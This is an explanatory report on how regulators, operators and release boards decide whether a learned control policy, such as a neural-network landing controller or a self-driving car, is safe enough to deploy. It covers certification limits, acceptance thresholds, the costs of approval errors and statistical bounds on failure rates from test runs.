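# Deciding whether a learned control policy is safe enough to deploy

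## What an approver has to decide about a learned policy

A learned control policy is a program that developers train, rather than write rule by rule, to control a machine. It is usually a neural network, which computes its outputs using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers have trained such policies to drive cars, fly drones, land aircraft and run industrial plant. Before a policy is used where a mistake can kill, an approver has to decide whether it may operate. The approver can be a company's release board, the operator who will use the machine, or a government regulator. The evidence is always incomplete, because nobody can test every situation the machine will meet.

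One example is the landing controller in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026). In a simplified two-dimensional simulation, it has to land an aircraft-like vehicle on a target despite wind, noisy sensors and an uncertain starting position.

### From observations to actions

A policy is a mathematical function π that maps the vehicle's state s to an action u, written u = π(s). At each time step, the landing controller receives six numbers: horizontal position, altitude, horizontal speed, vertical speed, pitch angle and the rate at which the pitch is changing. It returns a thrust setting and an elevator setting. Some policies instead pick the action at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The controller on a real aircraft receives camera images and instrument readings rather than the true state,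 so in practice the policy maps observations to actions, and its input includes any sensing errors.

There are two common ways to train such a function. In imitation learning, developers record skilled pilots landing, pair what the instruments showed at each moment with what the pilot did, and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the network's output matches the pilot's. In reinforcement learning, the controller attempts landings without demonstrations, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward at each step. The algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward.

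Bragg and Habli (2018) argue in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that the choice of reward has a critical effect on safety. Jiang and Yang rewarded stable touchdowns and penalised crashes, but still found unsafe touchdowns among the runs with comparatively high total reward. A long, smooth approach can earn enough reward to make up for hitting the ground too hard.

A landing controller also works in closed loop, meaning that each action changes what the policy senses next. A photo classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture, but if the landing controller raises the nose slightly too far, the aircraft slows, and the next decision has to start from that lower speed. Errors can build up this way, especially with imitation learning, because good pilots rarely drift far off the glide path and their recordings contain few examples of how to get back.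 A small mistake takes the policy into states for which its training offered little guidance, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. A controller that matches the pilot at 99% of recorded moments may therefore still land badly, so the natural unit of evidence is a whole landing, which engineers call a test run or rollout.

### What the approver would like to know

Someone has to decide whether each test run went well. Jiang and Yang count a landing as safe only if six conditions hold at touchdown: the vehicle is close enough to the target; its vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch are within limits; and the left and right legs both make firm contact. Because a safe landing must meet all six, the share of unsafe landings can be much higher than the failure rate of any one condition. If each condition fails in 1% of landings, the unsafe share could be anything from 1%, if all six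 fail in the same landings, to 6%, if no landing fails more than one.

The test runs have to use a single frozen copy of the policy, one that gets no further training. Jiang and Yang froze a controller after every million steps of training and tested each copy separately. The share of safe landings was 89.8% after two million steps, 78.9% after four million, 94.1% after seven million and 87.2% after eight million. Some of that variation is probably chance, since each copy got at most 100 test runs. Even so, an approver can't assume that a newer version is better, or that evidence about last month's weights applies to this month's. Runs from the training period don't count as evidence, because they may make the controller look safer than it is.

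An approver also has to consider where the system will operate. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it may operate, such as particular runways, weather and times of day. The operating distribution is how often each of those conditions occurs. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) uses the first term for both, but separating them is useful because the same policy can have very different failure rates under the same permitted conditions. As an invented example, suppose a controller fails once in 10,000 landings in calm air and once in 100 in gusts. It fails about once in 5,000 landings overall if 1% of landings are gusty, and about once in 480, roughly ten times as often, if 20% are.

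The approver needs to know the failure probability, which is the chance of a defined unsafe outcome per landing, hour or mile under a stated distribution of operating conditions. A failure probability has no definite meaning without that distribution.

### Why reviewing the code does not settle it

Approvers judge ordinary software more by how developers built it than by its measured failure rate. Durand and colleagues explain that under DO-178C, the main guidance in aviation, a developer links every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines and the results of those tests. A reviewer can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. The demands grow with the harm a failure could do, up to assurance level A, which covers catastrophic failures.

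Suppose an aircraft must descend no faster than half a metre per second below ten metres. If its landing controller is hand-written, a reviewer can find the line that checks for ten metres, read the rule that follows, and look up the tests just above and below that height. A learned controller has no such line. Its code is mostly generic arithmetic, much like that of a network that sorts photographs, and everything specific to landing is in the weights.

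Durand and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can trace a requirement to a neural network's weights. The network may have millions of weights, and different inputs use different subsets of them. Their values come from training on examples, not from physics or any requirement. And the intermediate layers compute quantities with no engineering meaning that a reviewer could check.

Tracing requirements to the training data is an imperfect substitute, though Durand and colleagues do want developers to keep careful records of the data. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) point out that the data then encode the detailed requirements, which nobody can readily link back to the general ones for functions such as perception. It would be hard to say, for example, which of 100,000 recorded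 landings implement the requirement to "cope with gusts".

Test coverage also loses its value for a neural network. For ordinary code, it measures how much of the program the tests have exercised, and a low figure means that parts of it are untested. But every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore produce 100% coverage, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

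A neural network that is frozen before deployment can give the same output every time it receives the same input, and Durand and colleagues deal only with models that do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) holds that neural networks break this assumption of repeatability, which is built into DO-178C. That is true of a policy that picks actions at random or keeps learning in service. For a repeatable policy, the main difficulty is that a correct answer to one camera image guarantees little about a slightly different image, because no written rule covers both.

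*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have made conventional assurance work up to level C, two steps below the top, for selected uses such as a network that classifies runway signs. A controller that lands the aircraft by itself would normally need a higher level. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee writing ED-324, the aviation standard meant to fill this gap, lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. According to the committee's slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will stop at level C and leave out reinforcement learning. An approver therefore has no settled procedure to follow for the landing controller.

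### The requirement that nobody wrote down

Even a perfect tracing method would have to start from a complete list of requirements. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that current certification regimes require a correct and complete specification before operation, and that no one can supply one for an open environment. "Drive safely" is the standard example. A driving instructor can recognise safe driving, but nobody has written out what it requires when a ball rolls into the road or a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Developers often use learning because they can't write the rule. Rueß and Burton call the difference between the function people intend and the one they specify the semantic gap.

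This gives the approver two separate questions. Verification asks whether the system meets its specification. Validation asks whether the specification is the right one.

Whether a controller meets the six touchdown conditions can differ from whether it is safe. A controller could meet them every time, and so pass verification, while skimming over a fuel truck parked short of the runway, because the conditions cover only the moment of touchdown. A controller that sensibly broke off its approach because a vehicle was on the runway would fail, since it never touched down. More test runs scored on the same six conditions would not reveal either problem. Someone who knows airports has to read the conditions and point out these problems.

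Other uses of "validation" can cause confusion. In machine learning, "validation data" means examples that developers use to tune a model. Jiang and Yang use "validation" for their test runs, which are verification as defined above.

### Who decides, and on what view of the evidence

A company's release board can in principle see everything, including the training data, the reward, the failed runs and the discarded versions, but it belongs to the organisation that wants to ship the product. As a partial remedy, Durand and colleagues propose that a separate quality or certification team hold a test set that the developers never see. An operator such as an airline typically gets a finished product with its documents, but it knows its own runways, weather and crews, so it may understand the operating distribution better than the developer does.

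A regulator works largely from what the applicant submits. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace approached the US Federal Aviation Administration about a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company's white paper covered the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The two sides then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules. This case was deliberately easy, since the network only gave advice and a pilot made every decision.

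Approvers inside and outside the company can draw different conclusions from the same test result. Two hundred safe landings out of two hundred are weaker evidence of safety if the developer ran the same trial on forty versions of the policy and submitted the one with the best score, but only someone inside the company may know that. Neither approver knows the policy's true failure probability.

### Four decisions and two kinds of error

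The approver can approve, reject, approve with limits, or ask for more testing. Jiang and Yang's procedure uses three of these options. From the 30th test run on, it approves, rejects or continues testing after each run, depending on how probable it is that the controller lands safely at least 95% of the time. That 95% figure suits a demonstration but is far too low for an airliner. Of twelve frozen versions of the controller, the procedure rejected nine and approved one. The other two were still undecided when the budget of 100 runs ran out. Testing can't continue indefinitely, and a controller can't be deployed while the decision is still pending.

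An approver who sets limits on a policy's use has to decide whether the policy is safe within those limits. If the approver bans landings in gusts, the failure rate of the hypothetical controller described earlier returns to one in 10,000, provided that somebody can reliably tell when the air is gusty. Regulators write such limits into permits.

An approver can make two kinds of error. A false approval accepts a system whose true failure probability is above the acceptance threshold, the highest failure probability the approver would accept. A false rejection refuses or delays a system that meets the threshold. One of the two controllers that Jiang and Yang left undecided had landed safely in 95.7% of its runs. A rule of approving anything above 95% would have passed it, even though they calculated only a 57% probability that it met the requirement.

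Jiang and Yang concentrate on false approvals, because these may do more serious harm, and leave false rejections for later work. That is a reasonable priority for a new aircraft system, but false rejections can also lead to deaths. If the learned controller would have crashed less often than the pilots it was meant to relieve, a needless delay leads to additional accidents, and no investigator will ever attribute them to the approver. Bragg and Habli make the related point that designing in excessive safety constraints may under some conditions make a system less safe overall.

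Outcomes are a poor guide to whether the approver made an error. A controller that fails on average once in a million landings may fail on its first day, but approving it was still correct if the threshold allowed that rate. A controller that fails on average once in a hundred landings has a 37% chance of completing a hundred without failing. With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter rule reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Reducing both requires better evidence.

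That evidence comes in several kinds. Test runs of the frozen version give a count of safe and unsafe landings, from which the approver can estimate the failure probability. Operating experience includes real conditions that no tester thought of, but it accumulates only after someone has let the system operate. Simulation allows far more landings than anyone could fly, but fast simulators simplify the physics and realistic ones run slowly (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022, *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*). Mathematical proof can show that the policy never breaks a stated rule within a model of the aircraft and its surroundings. Runtime safeguards, typically a monitor that checks the policy in flight and a simpler backup controller that takes over, reduce the harm when the policy errs. Human inspection of recorded landings or the network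 itself can reveal behaviour that no specification mentions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Developers therefore usually combine several in a safety case, a structured written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

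## How safe is safe enough

Before test results can support a decision, someone has to set the acceptance threshold. There are four main ways to do this: set a maximum failure rate, compare the system with the person or machine it replaces, ask whether further safety measures would be worth their cost, or ask whether the remaining risk is reasonable. The same system can pass under one approach and fail under another.

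### A fixed rate

The best-known safety limit comes from civil aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour on the probability of each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a malfunction that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. The limit is about one in ten million per flight hour for malfunctions that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for those that would significantly reduce the aircraft's safety margin.

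The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that hazards in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of them. That gave Concorde's systems a combined allowance of one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

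10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA's figures, such as one in a billion, apply to failures whose probability engineers can calculate, such as two hydraulic pumps failing on the same flight. The FAA states that they are not accident-rate goals. For design errors in complex systems, it relies on a disciplined development process like the one in DO-178C. If a landing controller descends too fast in gusts, the error is in its design, and no part has broken. An approver who used one in a billion as the controller's acceptance threshold would be applying a figure that regulators derived for calculable failures.

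### Comparison with what the system replaces

For cars, the usual starting point is the human driver. In 2017 a German government ethics commission held that automated driving should get a licence only if it promises less harm than human driving, a condition known as positive risk balance. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen accept this condition as necessary, but argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that it is hard to measure and not enough by itself.

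One difficulty is choosing which human drivers to compare the car with. Koopman (2024) notes in a set of slides that deaths per mile vary 3.4-fold between US states, and that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old. Roads differ just as much. If a company tests its cars where people crash a quarter as often as the national average, a car that crashes twice as often as those people will still look twice as safe as the average driver.

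Differences between vehicles also affect the comparison with human drivers. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars whose death rate is 10% below the existing fleet's only because they have automatic emergency braking. The computer driver could be worse than a person driving the same car, and a comparison with older cars would hide this. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters' estimated crash rate was 11% higher with an automation feature on than with it off. The right comparison depends on what people would use if the approver rejected the policy.

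It is also unclear how large the improvement should be. Koopman and Widen cite 2018 research by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

### Risk that is reasonable to leave

British safety regulation mainly requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A developer has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. If a second altimeter costs £50,000 and would prevent an expected £1 million of harm, the developer has to fit it, even if the landing controller already outperforms human pilots. The requirement sets no fixed level of risk, and it gets stricter as safety equipment gets cheaper. On its own, it could allow a very dangerous machine that nobody knows how to improve,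 so regulators usually combine it with an upper limit on risk.

In the United States and the European Union, the prevailing criterion for vehicles is "absence of unreasonable risk". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how the robotaxi company Waymo applies it. Waymo's reviewers consider twelve criteria before each release. For example, they compare the predicted collision rate at each level of severity with an adjusted human benchmark, and separately assess how the car behaves near pedestrians and cyclists. Other criteria cover cybersecurity and cars that stop where they shouldn't. The paper gives no numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't tell what result would make the reviewers refuse a release.

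In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman sees a gap in this criterion as regulators apply it, because a safety recall needs an identifiable defect. He imagines a city full of automated cars that all drive like an average 18-year-old. They might make the roads more dangerous without having any particular fault that an engineer could fix. The new UN rules for automated driving close this gap on paper. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers have to show that there is no unreasonable risk, and the system has to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

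### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport put a draft out for consultation in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

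The draft requires a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The department decided against a stricter standard, partly because nobody had defined one and partly because it expected one to delay safer cars.

The draft adds ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Two directly concern the safety threshold. Under Principle 6, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 10, they should be compared with unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers in similar places and circumstances.

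The draft sets no numerical safety target. The department expects British deployments to be too small, in the short to medium term, to show with statistical confidence whether a vehicle has met one, and collision figures become available only after the decision to authorise. It relies on behaviour instead, reasoning that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as them. This is the weakest step in the draft, because a human who shows good habits in a driving test can almost certainly also recognise an overturned lorry, while a learned policy might show the same habits and drive into it. The industry body ITS UK backs the draft, but its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

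### From a threshold to a decision

Even with a clear threshold, the approver won't know for certain whether the system meets it. *The Perfect is the Enemy of the Best* (Bendor and Kumar, 2005) describes the same problem for agencies such as the US drug regulator, which can approve bad drugs or reject good ones and has to balance the two errors. The right balance depends on how harmful each error is.

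Let C_FA be the cost of a false approval and C_FR the cost of a false rejection, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Let q be the probability that the system meets the threshold, which the approver calculates from the test results. Approving is a mistake with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FA. Rejecting is a mistake with probability q, so its expected cost is q × C_FR. Approval is the cheaper choice when

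(1 − q) × C_FA < q × C_FR

which rearranges to

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

If a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the approver should approve only when q is above 99%. If the two errors are equally bad, q only needs to be above 50%. Someone who sets the threshold at 95% is treating a false approval as 19 times as bad as a false rejection. Jiang and Yang left one controller undecided at a probability of 57%, and approving it would make sense only if a false approval were less than about 1.3 times as bad as a false rejection.

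The 99% is how sure the approver has to be, not how often the system has to succeed. For example, an approver could demand 99% certainty that a car kills someone less than once per 100 million miles.

Estimating the two costs is harder than doing the algebra. A system slightly over the threshold does much less harm than one a hundred times over, so C_FA is an average over all the ways the system could be too dangerous. It is lower if the operator starts with ten vehicles and can stop them quickly. A company's release board feels the lost revenue from a delay, while passengers and bystanders suffer most of the harm from a false approval. If the approver writes down the ratio of the two costs, other people can dispute it.

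### When another test is worth its cost

An approver who isn't sure enough can ask for another test, but only some tests are worth paying for. Suppose a false approval would cost $99 million, a false rejection would cost $1 million, and the probability q that the policy is safe enough is 97%. Approving has an expected cost of $2.97 million and rejecting has an expected cost of $970,000, so without more evidence the approver should reject.

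Now suppose there is a test that 90% of systems meeting the threshold would pass, and only 10% of those that don't. A pass would raise q to 99.7%, so the approver would approve a system that passed and reject one that failed. An unsafe system could still pass, with an expected cost of 3% × 10% × $99 million, or $297,000. A safe one could fail, with an expected cost of 97% × 10% × $1 million, or $97,000. The test would therefore reduce the total expected cost from $970,000 to $394,000, so it is worth paying up to $576,000 for it, including the cost of any delay it causes.

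A weaker test could be useless. If half of the unsafe systems would pass it, a pass would raise q only to 98.3%, and the approver would reject the system whatever the result.

Judging tests one at a time can also be a mistake. A single pass on the better test raises q from 90% to 98.8%, which isn't enough to approve, but two independent passes raise it to 99.9%. Planning to run the test twice and approve only after two passes would cut the expected cost from $900,000 to $270,000, but an approver who looked only one test ahead would never run the first test.

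### The dispute over early deployment

People have argued for years about how much harm a false rejection of self-driving cars would do. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made the best-known case that the harm would be large in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled 500 future scenarios, two of which appear in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one, automated cars go on sale in the US in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the near term in most.

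Very little of this benefit comes from the cars being 10% safer at first. If 40,000 people a year die on US roads and automated cars drive 1% of the miles, being 10% safer saves about 40 lives a year. The large totals depend on the cars spreading for decades and improving faster because they are on the road. If the delay were three years instead of twenty, or if developers could improve the cars nearly as fast with small test fleets, far fewer people would die because of the wait. The improvements would arrive as new software versions, each of which would need its own approval.

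Kalra didn't recommend approving anything that beats the average driver. A backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, so Kalra thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between" that policy and waiting for near-perfection. Kalra also pointed out that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety. (Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles; RAND states that this did not influence the work.)

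Koopman and Widen take up that last problem in their reply to Kalra and Groves, whose scenarios assume a car that is 10% safer. An approver has only an estimate of how safe the car is. There is about one death per 74 million miles on US roads, so checking a predicted death rate would take hundreds of millions of miles. Koopman still holds that no company has enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths. A fleet's past record can also be a misleading guide to its future safety, because every car runs the same software and one faulty update could cause many severe crashes at once.

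They also object on grounds of negligence. Courts don't excuse a person for having a good average, and someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a computer driver runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, they want the law to treat it as it would treat a person.

### How a lower total can hide a higher risk

Koopman and Widen also object that an average can hide harm shifted from one group to another. Suppose that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. Automated cars replace the old ones, and the next year 50 people die in vehicles and 30 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by 20%, but the risk to pedestrians has risen by 50% if they walk as much as before.

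Koopman gives a more extreme example with real figures. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and 7,522 of those killed in 2022 were pedestrians. If automated cars tripled the pedestrian deaths and eliminated all the others, about 22,600 people would die each year. A company could truthfully advertise that automated cars had cut road deaths by more than 40%. Pedestrians, including those who could never afford a ride, would bear all of the remaining risk.

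Koopman instead proposes several separate requirements, all of which a car must meet. It must do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, must not substantially raise the risk for any identifiable group, and must not drive in ways that would make a person lose their licence. It must also drive defensively and comply with safety standards. Once a car meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to wait for perfection. Koopman therefore disagrees with Kalra and Groves about whether a better average is enough, and whether anyone can yet measure it.

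Protecting each group separately can lead to more deaths overall. In the city with 100 deaths, refusing the new cars would save ten pedestrians a year but lose thirty vehicle occupants. Koopman's case for refusing rests partly on fairness to people who get none of the benefit and partly on a prediction that the public won't accept such cars. The fairness argument would hold even if the prediction were wrong. Checking groups separately can also produce false alarms. An approver who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level will, on average, find one whose risk appears to have changed purely by chance.

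Separate requirements also make approval harder under the cost rule, because q becomes the probability that the system meets all of them. An approver who is 99% sure of each of three requirements may be only 97% sure of all three together, which isn't enough when a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false rejection. It is also harder to be 99% sure about cyclists or children than about road users as a whole, since there is less data on them.

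## Estimating a failure rate from a limited number of test runs

A landing controller that succeeds in 10 test runs out of 10 has the same success rate as one that succeeds in 200 out of 200. Jiang and Yang use this example to show why a success rate alone isn't enough to approve a controller. A controller that crashes on average once in every 10 landings has a 35% chance of completing 10 without a crash, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of completing 200. The approver needs a way to infer from such counts what the failure probability could be.

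### The highest failure probability that fits the results

Suppose that all n test runs succeed. If the failure probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the solution of

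(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ten clean runs give an upper bound of 26%, and 200 give 1.5%.

If a policy completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is close to 3/n, provided n is more than about 20. This approximation is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Showing that a failure probability is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

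If some runs failed, the approver instead finds the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%. Statisticians call this value the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two people who published the method in 1934. Four failures in 100 runs give an upper bound of 8.9%, more than twice the observed rate.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound for buyers who receive a learned policy from a supplier and can't look inside it. The paper rejects the simpler formula found in many textbooks, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, because that formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If no run fails, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even after only three runs.

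To show with 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time, a buyer needs 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one does, 105 if two do and 306 if ten do. Policies that fail just under 5% of the time need by far the most runs. With 100 failures, for example, the buyer needs 2,275 runs, which is an observed failure rate of 4.4%.

A 95% confidence level means that, over repeated sets of test runs, the method gives a bound below the true failure probability at most 5% of the time, whatever that probability is. It does not mean that this particular policy's failure probability has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

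### The probability that a policy meets the threshold

The cost rule in the previous section uses that probability, q. To calculate q, the approver has to specify how plausible each success rate was before the test. Statisticians call this specification a prior. Jiang and Yang use a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible.

Each test result then shifts the plausibility towards success rates that make the result likely. With a uniform prior, S safe landings and F unsafe ones lead to a standard bell-like curve, the Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F. The probability q is the share of the area under the curve that lies above the required success rate. If the requirement is 95% and there have been no failures in n runs, this simplifies to

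q = 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

Ten clean runs give a q of 43%, and 200 give a q of 99.997%. Reaching a q of 95% takes 58 clean runs. The exact bound requires 59, so the two methods nearly agree here.

They can differ much more with another prior. Suppose the approver decides that the developer's record with earlier controllers should count as 18 safe landings. The new controller then needs only 40 clean runs. That may be reasonable, but somebody has to justify the figure of 18, and the developer has an interest in making it large.

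### How Jiang and Yang decide

Jiang and Yang score each simulated landing on the six touchdown conditions described earlier. In the simulator's units, the limits are 0.20 for distance from the target, 0.15 for vertical speed, 0.10 for pitch angle and 0.15 for the difference between actual and desired horizontal speed.

The requirement is 95% safe landings, and they recalculate q after each run. From run 30 to run 100, they approve the policy if q is at least 0.95, reject it if q is 0.05 or less, and otherwise fly another landing. Four unsafe landings in the first 30 are enough to reject it.

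They applied this to ten versions trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and two trained with another, SAC. The names below include the number of training steps in millions.

| Version | Safe landings | q | Outcome | Runs until outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1M | 41.3% | 0.0000 | Reject | 30 |
| PPO-2M | 89.8% | 0.0123 | Reject | 32 |
| PPO-7M | 94.1% | 0.2415 | Undecided | 100 |
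| PPO-10M | 95.7% | 0.5729 | Undecided | 100 |
| SAC-1M | 88.0% | 0.0016 | Reject | 30 |
| SAC-2M | 99.0% | 0.9645 | Approve | 74 |

The result for PPO-10M was inconclusive because a controller with a true success rate of 94% could easily have done as well by luck. If PPO-10M really fails about 4% of the time, it would need roughly a thousand runs to show that it meets the requirement, based on the figures from GS and colleagues. SAC-2M had a much larger margin and could pass within 100 runs, though the requirement still allows one bad landing in twenty.

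### Checking the procedure

The approval of SAC-2M at run 74 can't be right as described. With a uniform prior, q reaches 0.95 at run 58 if there have been no failures and at run 92 if there has been one. With two failures it takes 123 runs, which is over the limit. So the rule can approve a controller only at run 58 or run 92. By run 74, a controller with no failures would already have passed, and a controller with one failure would have a q of 0.89.

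Jiang and Yang seem to have calculated q from 100 runs for every version. The published q of 0.9645 for SAC-2M matches 99 safe landings in 100, and the 0.0123 for PPO-2M matches 90 in 100, although testing of PPO-2M supposedly ended at run 32. However, the success rates don't quite fit this explanation, since 95.7% of 100 runs isn't a whole number of landings.

This doesn't change the decision on SAC-2M. If it had one failure in 100 runs, the rule would have approved it at run 58 or run 92, depending on when the failure happened. But either the reported saving in test runs is wrong or the program used a different rule from the one in the paper. An approver who received this result should ask for the outcome of every run in order. They could then repeat the whole calculation in a few minutes.

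A bigger gap is that Jiang and Yang didn't measure how often their rule approves controllers it shouldn't, which they leave for future work. For the rule as stated, that rate can be calculated from the two ways a controller can pass. It must have either no failures in 58 runs, or exactly one in the first 58 and none in the next 34.

| True rate of safe landings | Chance of approval within 100 runs |
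|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 93% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 7.8% |
| 97% | 28% |
| 99% | 79% |

The rule is quite good at keeping out bad controllers but much worse at approving good ones. A controller that lands safely 97% of the time, comfortably above the requirement, has only a 28% chance of approval. Most of the unapproved controllers with that success rate would run out of test runs or be rejected early.

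A controller that lands safely just under 95% of the time passes nearly 8% of the time, even though approval requires 95% certainty. This can happen because the certainty applies to the group of controllers that pass. At most 5% of that group should be bad, provided that the safe-landing rates of the developer's controllers are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In practice they won't be. Suppose nine in ten of a developer's controllers land safely 93% of the time and the rest do so 99% of the time. Then about 19% of the approved controllers would be bad, nearly four times the 5% the approver expected as a maximum.

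### High reward and unsafe behaviour

These calculations require a count of unsafe runs. Researchers often report average reward instead, which can be high even when a policy is often unsafe. GS and colleagues tested policies that steer a simulated robot to a goal and collect penalty points for unsafe behaviour on the way. They counted a run as unsafe if it collected more than 100 points. A policy trained with PPO reached the goal in all 10,000 runs but exceeded the limit in 10.6% of them. For a simulated car, 19.5% of runs exceeded the limit.

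They also compared two versions of another algorithm, TRPO, on the same goal-reaching task with slight noise in the robot's movements. The ordinary version earned an average reward of 27.0 and failed in 12% of runs. A version whose training also accounted for the safety penalty earned 21.7 and failed in 3%, so choosing by reward would have selected the version that failed four times as often.

Counting only safety violations can be misleading, because a policy can avoid them by stopping before it finishes the task. GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if the policy either doesn't finish the task or breaks the safety limit. One of their car policies broke the limit in 3.7% of runs and didn't finish the task in 10.1%. Its failure rate on the combined measure was 13.7%.

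The result also depends heavily on what counts as unsafe. For the safer TRPO policy under small deliberate disturbances, the average upper bound on the failure probability was 3.3% with the limit at 100 penalty points and 47.5% with the limit at 25. After 10,000 runs there is hardly any statistical uncertainty left, and more runs can't help with choosing the limit.

### When test runs are not independent

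All the formulas so far assume that runs are independent, given the policy's failure probability. Twenty landings on the same calm afternoon don't meet this assumption. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures can cluster. Driving conditions may change suddenly and cause a self-driving car to make a series of mistakes. An error may also corrupt the software's internal state, making the next attempt more likely to fail.

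To see how much this matters, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers: the overall failure probability x, and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The chance of n successes in a row is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, a failure on one run does not make a failure on the next more likely, and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every run repeats the outcome of the one before, and the formula gives 1 − x however large n is, so a thousand successes are no stronger evidence than one.

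Real tests lie somewhere in between. A controller that fails 5% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 58 independent runs without a failure. If half of its failures are followed by another on the next run, the overall failure rate is the same, but the chance of 58 clean runs rises to 21%. The approver would have to require 112 clean runs to bring that chance back down to 5%.

Approvers rarely know λ. Salako and Zhao let them state how strongly they doubt independence, and calculate the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with those doubts. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Their work on correlated tests also shows that a record with a few failures sometimes justifies more confidence than a perfect one. Isolated failures show that the runs weren't all copies of each other, but a perfect record could mean either that the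 system is good or that the tests were all alike. If an approver starts with too little confidence in the system, further clean runs can eventually lower that confidence.

Repeated starting positions cause a similar problem. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a policy that folds towels with a pair of robot arms. They ran each version 50 times, ten times from each of five starting positions. This is fine for comparing the versions on those five positions. But if an approver wanted a failure rate for towels in any position, and the starting position largely decided the outcome, 50 runs without a failure would provide little more evidence than five. The upper bound on the failure probability would be about 45% instead of 6%.

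Independent runs are easier to arrange in a simulator. GS and colleagues reset their simulator before every run and randomly draw a new starting state and new disturbances. Independence does not ensure that simulated runs resemble real ones.

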